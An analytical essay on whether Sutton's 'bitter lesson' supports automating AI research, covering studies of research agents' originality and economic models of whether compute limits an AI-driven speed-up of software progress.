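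Sutton restated the lesson in a 26-word post on X in May 2026. He recalled the post in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Javed to build agents that never stop learning. As he remembered it, he told researchers in the post not to let human knowledge distract them, and to work on methods that scale with computation, like search and learning. He added, "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation."

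That clarification counts against using the lesson to argue that discoveries hardly matter. Sutton thinks the job of AI researchers is to find better algorithms, and he objects only to algorithms that can't make use of more hardware.

In the same interview, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Learning from the internet let developers use far more computation than before, but the internet is finite and the world is vastly bigger. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion through Oak Lab, although he was arguing for learning from experience decades before the company existed.

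### Whose knowledge is in the model

Anna Rogers, who works on natural language processing, found a gap in the lesson that Sutton only touches on in his remarks. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, she separates two readings of the essay. The hard reading is that scale is all you need, while the soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation.

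Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard reading, since the largest models still have faults that nobody knows how to fix, such as making false statements and mistaking the text they are processing for instructions. The case against automating AI research leans towards this reading, because it treats discoveries as nearly irrelevant beside compute. Sutton fairly clearly rejects the hard reading in his remark about fancy algorithms.

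The case for automation depends on the soft reading, and Rogers asks whose knowledge Sutton's essay is about. Sutton describes researchers who build their own understanding of a subject into a system. Nobody built the grammar of English into GPT-3, so by this standard language models are a success for computation. But people wrote the text that GPT-3 learned from, and the essay doesn't address that dependence. Rogers calls the omission a loophole, since if relying on human knowledge is a weakness, relying on it for training data ought to be one too.

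Rogers thinks the games at the start of Sutton's essay misled its readers. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to study, and get equally reliable information from each. But people have to write text, developers have to take what exists, and its quality depends on why it was written. She thinks text generated by models has the same problem, since the generating model also learned from people. In her slides for the conference, she allows that generated text can teach a model the form of a summary, but says that facts and new linguistic patterns have to keep coming from people.

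Rogers also sees hand-built knowledge returning through the choice of training data. Developers now test which mixture of data gives the best scores on chosen benchmarks. She compares this to the older practice in symbolic AI of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

Learning from text is still learning, and it works at enormous scale. Sutton and Rogers both grant most of this. One general procedure extracts grammar, facts and programming skill from the same documents, and it extracts more when developers give it more computation. Backing language models is therefore different from writing a theory of phonemes into a speech recogniser. But this argument only covers what a model can get out of text. A model could be a perfectly general method for absorbing what people know and still be unable to add to it.

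Rogers's argument applies less easily to AI research than to language. She says that dependence on people is unavoidable where human knowledge is a large part of what a system models, and she contrasts this with physics and abstract logic. An agent can find out whether a new optimizer trains a network faster by running the training, whatever people have written on the subject. This makes machine learning closer to Go than to conversation, although a training run costs far more than a game. The backbone's suggestions may all come from human writing, but the agent can use training results to choose between them.

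### How original the agents' methods are

An agent that only repeats what it absorbed would be a poor candidate for a method that discovers. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far agents' methods depart from published ones on six tasks: recognising bird species in photographs, classifying emotions in short texts, two problems about networks of linked items, and two forecasting problems. For these tasks they collected 327 methods by human researchers, with their papers and any available code.

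For each task they broke the human methods down into modules, such as the part that prepares the data or the part that makes the final prediction, and listed the choices that people had made for each module. Language models drafted this design space and human experts corrected it until they were satisfied. Every method then becomes a list of choices, one per module, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. An agent's method gets its distance to the nearest human method:

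*d*(*a*) = min over all human methods *h* of (number of modules where *a* and *h* differ)

A distance of 0 means that some published method made the same choice in every module. Settings and small differences in code don't count.

Six agents attempted each task twice, once with access to the human papers and code and once without, for a total of 72 combinations. Three of the agents ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, each with a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro or GLM 5.2. Each attempt had up to 24 hours on one graphics chip and could submit ten solutions. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 combinations, but 8 of those were on the emotion task, and no agent did so on three of the tasks.

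Of the agents' methods, 45.3% had a distance of 0 and another 28.4% had a distance of 1. Of all the choices inside the design spaces, 95.3% were ones people had already made. Only 23 methods (3.2%) did not fit the design space, and none of them ranked in the top quarter for its task. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents mostly reuse and recombine what people have designed.

The agents relied heavily on memory. Five of the six could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods for the task in only 2 of 60 combinations. When the researchers supplied papers, the agents opened 5.4% of them. Having the papers improved the score in 20 comparisons and lowered it in 15.

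How close an agent stays to human designs also depends on its harness. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and MLEvolve, an evolutionary system, both used GPT-5.5 in this experiment. Only 16.4% of MLEvolve's methods were within a distance of 1, compared with at least 68.1% for each of the other agents. MLEvolve's unusual designs did not improve its results, which were level with Codex's or worse. But departing from human practice can help. The best method for weather forecasting was at a distance of 3, and its error was 4.6% below that of the best human method.

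The paper's headline figure, that 96.8% of agents' methods fall inside human-derived design spaces, is less damning than it sounds, because when an agent made a new choice for an existing module, the researchers added that choice to the space and counted the method as inside. A 2016 design space for translation programs might have had a module for how the program combines information from different words, with choices such as an LSTM or a convolution. Under the same rule, attention would probably have been added as another choice for that module, and the Transformer would have counted as inside the space.

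Smith (2026), an independent researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *The Little Scientist*. Smith built an agent that had to follow the scientific method: state a hypothesis, predict a score, write the code, test it, and explain any difference from the prediction. A second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem whenever the first got stuck. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. A program's score is the chance that it ranks a real binding sequence above a fake one, so guessing would score 0.5. The agent's program scored 0.842 on data for 132 proteins, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster.

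Smith then tested which steps had helped by comparing ten versions of the agent, with ten runs of each, on a small practice benchmark. As a control, he asked the same model, GLM-4.7, for independent one-shot solutions and calculated the expected best of 15, about as many as a run of the agent produced. Seven of the ten versions did no better than this control. The full scientific method did worse, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The only version that clearly beat the control on every comparison had a minimal prompt containing the problem, a way to test solutions, a baseline and the agent's last attempt.

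On held-out data for 53 proteins, that advantage also disappeared. The best program from any of the ten versions scored 0.8774, and the best one-shot program scored 0.8757. An evolutionary system reached 0.8819 in one run, but Smith found that no result above the model's best one-shot attempt could be repeated. He calls what the agents did mining rather than building, because they sampled what training had put into the model and used the tests to pick out the good samples.

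This finding comes from one task, one author and one model, which is at least a generation older than the GLM that Yang and colleagues used. If one-shot attempts do as well, the model could already write a program like Smith's when training ended. It doesn't follow that somebody had already written the program down, because it combined well-known steps with two strategies that Smith did not find in any existing tool.

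Even taken at face value, mining might count as the kind of method Sutton meant. Generating candidates and testing them is search in his sense, and a model that learned more would generate better candidates. But Smith's results from drawing more samples count against the agents. In one of his two sets of one-shot programs, picking the top scorer on the practice benchmark gave worse results on the held-out data as the set grew, because larger sets were more likely to include a program that scored well on the benchmark but failed on real data. In the other set, the results levelled off. Search benefits from more computation only if test scores distinguish good candidates from bad ones, and the benchmark scores stopped doing that as the sets grew.

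Defenders of research agents point out that people recombine too. The Transformer combined attention, which translation programs already used, with shortcut connections from image classifiers. Neither study has a human baseline that would settle the matter. Yang and colleagues built their design space from human methods, so those methods necessarily fall inside it. A fair comparison would build a separate space for each human method from the papers that came before it, then measure the distance in the same way. Perhaps half of published methods would also differ from an earlier one by a module or less.

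So we can't conclude from the share of recombined methods that agents are less original than people, or that they are as original. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from two discoveries, and if progress depends on a few large steps, we can learn little from the typical method about who will make the next one. Yang and colleagues looked at roughly 700 agent methods, each the work of a day or less, and a sample of 700 ordinary human projects might well have missed the Transformer.

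### Experiments as experience

Sutton's own writing supports research agents better than the argument from recombination does. Research agents run experiments, and in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) count running code and observing the result as a step towards learning from experience. They argue that human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that an agent that never tests its ideas against the world becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". In their example, an agent trained on the thinking of a thousand years ago might have explained the physical world in theistic terms, and could have moved beyond them only through experiments.

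Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from chatbots by living in one long stream of experience, acting directly on their environment, getting rewards from its response, and planning in terms of consequences. Karpathy's loop fits this description quite well. The agent acts by running code, and its reward is a measured error rate, which Silver and Sutton list with accuracy and efficiency among the signals that can serve as rewards. People who rate untested ideas can only reward what they already appreciate, whereas an idea tested in a training run can earn a reward even if every expert would have dismissed it.

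Silver and Sutton's main example, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the interview with Patel, Sutton said mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning, while the empirical world has to be learned. AI research is somewhere between the two, because a computer can check its score but nobody can derive from first principles whether a training recipe will work.

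The difficulty is learning from a long stream of experience. A research agent's record of its experiments is text in its context, and its weights don't change during the project. Sutton has taken different positions on whether this counts as learning. In a footnote to their paper, Silver and Sutton write that an agent may adapt to its experience by any means, including within its context. But in an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton dismissed in-context learning because the weights never change.

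Developers do change the weights between versions, partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but people build most of those tasks. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that make training environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the view that the reinforcement learning stage takes more knowledge engineering than pre-training did. Javed asked Sequoia Capital's interviewers who would produce the training data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on vacation.

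That is a good question about chatbots, but it settles nothing about research agents, because the agents are supposed to take over those engineers' work. If the agents could build useful environments, humans would no longer be the bottleneck Javed describes. Javed himself thinks agents should learn from simulators "they make themselves".

The results so far suggest that agents make poor use of the experience available to them. Yang and colleagues' agents could submit ten solutions and see a score for each, but a typical attempt covered only 3.5 different designs. Smith asked his agents to predict a range for each new score. The actual score fell inside that range 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version. The misses were usually on the low side, and the predictions got no better as a run went on. An agent that was building an understanding of the problem should have improved. The reinforcement-learning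 rule that Oh and colleagues' system discovered did get better with more experience, but that system adjusted its own weights in response to every result.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Both sides can cite the history of Go programs. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves, and beat the earlier program 100 games to 0.

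AlphaGo shows that a system can learn from human examples and then surpass the people who supplied them, provided it can practise and reliably tell a win from a loss. This answers the strongest version of the worry about language models, that a system that starts with human text can never go beyond it. AlphaGo Zero shows that the human examples were unnecessary and that the program did better without them. Sutton expects language models to be surpassed in the same way, though he has since put the point more gently. In Sequoia Capital's interview, he said that people will copy experienced robots and let the copies go on learning instead of training each one from scratch.

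The comparison with Go has limits. Go has complete rules, a simulated game is a real game, and the winner is always clear. Karpathy's loop comes close to these conditions because it has a fixed script and a single metric. Research also involves choosing which problem to work on and noticing when the metric no longer measures the right thing, and these tasks don't come close to meeting the same conditions.

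People at DeepMind, not AlphaGo, built AlphaGo Zero, and they were far weaker at Go than either program. Patel asked Sutton a related question. He wanted to know whether it might make sense to have millions of AI researchers craft solutions by hand, if general methods made them as capable as people and their number grew as fast as compute. Sutton replied that if these researchers weren't already superhuman, the knowledge they imparted wouldn't be superhuman either. When Patel brought up AlphaZero as an example of a superhuman system that improved on another, Sutton said that it improved by not using human knowledge, and asked why anyone would want to bring in another agent's expertise.

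His answer works against agents that write their own expertise into a system, as the early chess programmers did, but not against agents that design better learners. DeepMind's researchers had no superhuman knowledge of Go to give their program, so they designed one that could acquire it. An agent might do the same without being superhuman at anything.

The case for automating AI research requires only that language models be good enough to find the methods that replace them, even if they don't meet Sutton's standard themselves. Patel drew this conclusion in a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he predicted that if language models reach human-level intelligence first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. Sutton told him that people will design AIs and that those AIs will design others, but he did not say that the first AIs to design others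 would be language models.

Sutton also did not claim that his essay could decide the question. When Patel asked whether adding complexity by hand would still be a mistake if billions of AI researchers were doing it, Sutton said he was more interested in whether an AI with extra computing power should enlarge itself or send out copies to learn things and report back. He said the bitter lesson was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

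## Whether research itself is limited by compute

An agent that thinks of a better optimizer still has to train a network with it to find out whether it works, and training takes chips. If every idea needed a training run and the laboratory had no more chips than before, even brilliant agents would add little, however many there were. So the case against automating AI research doesn't depend on agents making only small discoveries.

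### Pandey's alternative

Pandey objects to the idea of endless algorithmic self-improvement partly because research is "compute-bound". He suggests starting a few agents on pre-training experiments and seeing how quickly the Nvidia H100 chips run out.

He still sees a route to self-improvement. If more compute and energy are the most reliable way to advance AI, then AI systems should work on producing them, which he thinks depends on real-world science. His example is a superconductor that works at high temperatures. A language model trained on terabytes of physics would propose materials, and its reward would rise with the temperature at which a material superconducts. Simulations would give quick feedback, and robots would make some of the materials and measure them.

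Pandey wrote this while working for Periodic Labs, a company that builds laboratories of this kind, and he ends by inviting readers to join it. He therefore had a commercial reason to prefer physical science to better algorithms. He gives no measurements of how far compute limits research. His proposal also relies on discoveries, such as a superconductor found by a machine, which he values because it would increase the supply of compute.

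The hardware route is also slow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a laboratory can use better software in its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Clune, Sutton's long-time collaborator Andrew Barto, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

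Laboratories' spending suggests that Pandey is right about the importance of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models are similar. But a large budget for experiments shows only that companies find them worth the money at current prices, not how much faster a company could progress with the same chips and far more or far better researchers.

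### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Let *K* be experiment compute, *L* the labour of people and agents, and *Y* the speed of software progress:

*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the start, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other. *K*, *L* and *Y* are multiples of today's levels, so *K* = 1 and *L* = 1 give *Y* = 1.

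If *ρ* is above 0, a laboratory can speed up research without limit by adding labour alone. If *ρ* is exactly 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*). More labour then always helps, but doubling it less than doubles the speed. If *ρ* is below 0, compute and labour are complements, and a shortage of either limits how much the other can speed up research.

To find the ceiling, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow without limit. Because *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears, which leaves

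*Y*max = *α*^(1/*ρ*)

With equal weights (*α* = 0.5) and *ρ* = −0.2, the maximum speed-up is 0.5^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same weights and rounds the result to about 30. On these assumptions, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster than today.

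The ceiling moves a long way with small changes in *ρ*. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula gives these speeds, as multiples of today's:

| *ρ* | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A 10,000-fold increase in labour is plausible. Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the number a model uses to do a day's worth of research, and get the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's. It is also based on the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, and those chips can't run experiments while they are running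 agents. Agents and experiments already compete for compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The table also shows that a ceiling alone doesn't make automation unimportant. At *ρ* = −0.4, a laboratory could still make more than five years of progress at today's pace in one year, at least at first. Progress would then slow down, because ideas get harder to find and extra labour no longer makes up for this near the ceiling. But a few years at five times today's speed would be a large effect, and only values of *ρ* near −1 make automation look unimportant.

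The ceiling depends just as much on the weight *α*. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, Cunningham and colleagues explain, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. For compute today, that percentage is *α* in the formula. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which would make *α* about 0.59. The ceiling at *ρ* = −0.2 would then be 14 instead of 32, and with an *α* of two thirds it would be less than 8.

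Limited compute can also prevent runaway progress even when progress has no ceiling. Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If labour is the only input, any value above 1 means acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that a fully automated laboratory would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, but they leave out limits on compute and data.

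Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made these estimates, also treat compute as an input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they give compute a weight of about two thirds and set *ρ* to 0. This cuts the effective returns by a factor of about three, to below 1, because doubling labour then raises research effort by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). The unadjusted returns would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. On these numbers, a laboratory full of automated researchers would start out faster than today's and then gradually slow down.

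### Disputes over the value of *ρ*

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon run out of compute, citing, for example, a 2014 estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many thousands. The estimates also include the number of workers but not how clever or fast they are. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

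Estimates of *ρ* over longer periods are also closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of labour well at first but eventually invent ways of working that suit it. Forethought thinks that fast agents might reorganise research in days or weeks.

These arguments cast doubt on −0.4 but give less support for any other number. Forethought settles on a range between −0.2 and 0, mainly because the note's author finds a maximum speed-up of less than about 10 implausible. This is an intuition about the speed-up itself, informed by asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping unpromising ones early. The author estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone raises effective compute by a factor of 100,000 within a year.

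Some critics reject the model itself because of the history of deep learning. They estimate that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, while human labour on frontier research has grown by only three or four. If compute and labour were strong complements, such uneven growth should have left one of them nearly worthless.

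The formula shows how large this problem is. Suppose the two inputs matter equally today and *ρ* is −0.4. The ratio of compute to labour was 10,000 to 100,000 times lower in 2012, so compute would have been 40 to 100 times as important as labour then. It would have provided about 98% or 99% of the benefit from adding a little of both, and extra researchers would have been almost useless. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but they have spent heavily on it.

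The model's defenders can reply that the relevant input is the number of experiments, and that useful experiments have grown along with AI models. An experiment that was informative in 2012 may be useless for understanding a model trained with a hundred million times more compute. If researchers need experiments at, say, 1% of the size of the largest training run, the number they can run hasn't grown by eight orders of magnitude and may even have fallen. This version avoids the historical objection because the two inputs have changed by much more similar amounts.

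Forethought thinks that if this reply were right, software progress would already have slowed. The world can run far fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet progress hasn't slowed. Forethought also expects researchers to learn how to extrapolate from smaller experiments. The record on this is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling rules as evidence that extrapolation from very small scales already works, but Kaplan's rule later needed correcting.

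The required size of experiments also affects whether software progress loosens the compute limit. If experiments only need to reach a fixed level of performance, an algorithm that halves the compute needed for that level lets a laboratory run twice as many. But if experiments must keep pace with the largest model, the laboratory will also use the better algorithm in its main training run. The experiments then have to match a more capable model, and the number the laboratory can run stays the same.

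### What companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how replaceable compute is from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It gives *ρ* directly:

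*ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

A *σ* above 1 therefore means no ceiling, and a *σ* below 1 means there is one.

When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in plain operations, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which means labour could replace compute without limit. They then measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though the price of an operation fell. With this measure, the estimate of *σ* dropped to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative *σ*, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and at 0 extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

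The estimate for large experiments rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and most lacked figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, so the close fit is not much evidence for the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its compute in 2024 outside final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio, though the two figures may define research differently.

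The estimate for plain operations is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, *σ* fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but their main estimate was above 1. A *σ* of 0.89 corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 325 times today's speed. The margin of error includes values of *σ* above 1, at which there would be no ceiling.

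The elasticity may also change as laboratories add agents. Whitfill has suggested that progress could accelerate for a while and then die down if *σ* falls below 1 over time. Estimates from the past decade, when nearly all researchers were human, could completely fail to reflect such a change.

A laboratory could measure the trade-off much better by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Cunningham and colleagues add that using agents in place of human teams would make such a trial cheaper. But a trial with today's agents might overstate how much compute limits research, since most of them did worse on a benchmark when they could divide their own compute budget. A laboratory could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

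### The final training run

Even if agents could test every idea without using any compute, a laboratory would still need chips to train the model that uses the ideas. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho describes this as a bottleneck that is missing from existing forecasts. He knows of no model of self-improving AI that treats growing training compute as a source of software progress. Even models that account for the compute used in experiments may therefore greatly overstate what additional researchers could do with the same hardware.

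Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let *A* be the quality of a laboratory's algorithms and *T* its training compute. Forecasters usually assume that capability depends on *A* × *T*, so that a better algorithm always helps. In the extreme case, capability is instead

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

As long as *A* is smaller than *T*, a better algorithm raises capability. Once *A* is as large as *T*, further improvements don't raise capability until the laboratory gets more training compute, even if agents keep discovering better methods. Real progress is probably somewhere between the two formulas. Gundlach and colleagues' figures, as Cunningham and colleagues report them, imply pre-training gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scales and 2.5 times at the largest.

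Ho thinks agents might get around the limit by finding methods that greatly improve results at today's scale, or many modest improvements that work at any scale. He suspects this is hard, because otherwise people would probably have found such methods already. That argument is reasonable for researchers of human ability, but weaker for systems more capable than the people who have looked so far.

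Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues note that the largest runs can last three months or more, and adding agents doesn't speed up a run already under way. A laboratory could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly training an existing model further, but nobody knows how much this can improve the model.

### Measurements from 2026

Several studies published in 2026 ask whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, look for the point at which progress would keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

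(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The last quantity is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. The researchers set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore leads to another 1% gain only if the 0.065-point rise in ECI increases research effort by 1%, or about 15% per full point.

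They estimated the actual productivity gain per point by comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI tools helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Taken at face value, a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold to reach it.

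Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also covers only engineers' labour, and research needs compute too. If labour has a weight of one third, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The laboratories would then be much further from the threshold than the headline comparison suggests.

But the threshold depends on how fast software improves. With Ho's best guess of 10 times a year instead of 3, and everything else the same, it falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. With Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale rate of 1.5 times a year, it rises to about 42%. The conclusion that AI isn't yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore sensitive to a number that researchers know only roughly. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and expect the benefit from each extra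 point to be growing.

Other measurements point to a large effect on labour. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. At Anthropic, the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A laboratory could report all of these gains without its models improving any faster, if its researchers produced experiments more quickly than its chips could run them. To detect a compute limit, a laboratory would have to measure how its rate of progress changed while its compute stayed the same.

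*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can help research. More capable systems can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient ones can do more work per chip on tasks that AI already does. Tadepalli finds that acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

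In each case a return above 1 is enough, and his central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the one for efficiency ranges from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of his simulations. That share rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

But Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers and deliberately leaves out experiments and training runs, so the 49% does not account for the limits they impose. If either limit is strong, the true chance of an acceleration could be much lower. His result shows that compute can be scarce even without those limits, because a fixed number of chips can run only so many agents, and running more requires efficiency gains.

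### Whether Sutton's essay favours any value of *ρ*

Pandey appeals to the bitter lesson when he says that research is compute-bound, but Sutton's essay is about decades in which computation kept getting cheaper. Sutton mentions fixed compute only as the mistaken assumption that led researchers to rely on their own knowledge. His remark suggests that if forecasters hold compute constant and add automated researchers, those agents would have to rely on better ideas, but it doesn't indicate how much progress those ideas would bring.

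Sutton's historical cases don't fit the production function well either. In chess, computation replaced expertise, which suggests a *ρ* above 0. But then expertise could also replace computation, and Sutton argues that it couldn't. He says that built-in knowledge plateaus, which suggests a *ρ* below 0. In that case, computation would also plateau unless expertise grew with it, which contradicts his claim that general methods keep improving with more computation.

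The CES function treats compute and labour symmetrically, but Sutton does not. Some critics of the CES model have suggested a function for AI research that is closer to his view, in which extra compute always helps but extra labour multiplies the result only up to some limit. This has the odd consequence that a laboratory that kept increasing both inputs would eventually gain nothing from additional researchers, however much compute it had.

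Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" does not establish how much compute limits research. The experts he describes built knowledge of chess or speech into programs, whereas researchers deciding which experiment to run are looking for methods that use computation well. He also never estimates how much an extra researcher adds when the number of chips stays the same. The claim that compute puts a low ceiling on automated research therefore needs evidence about experiments.
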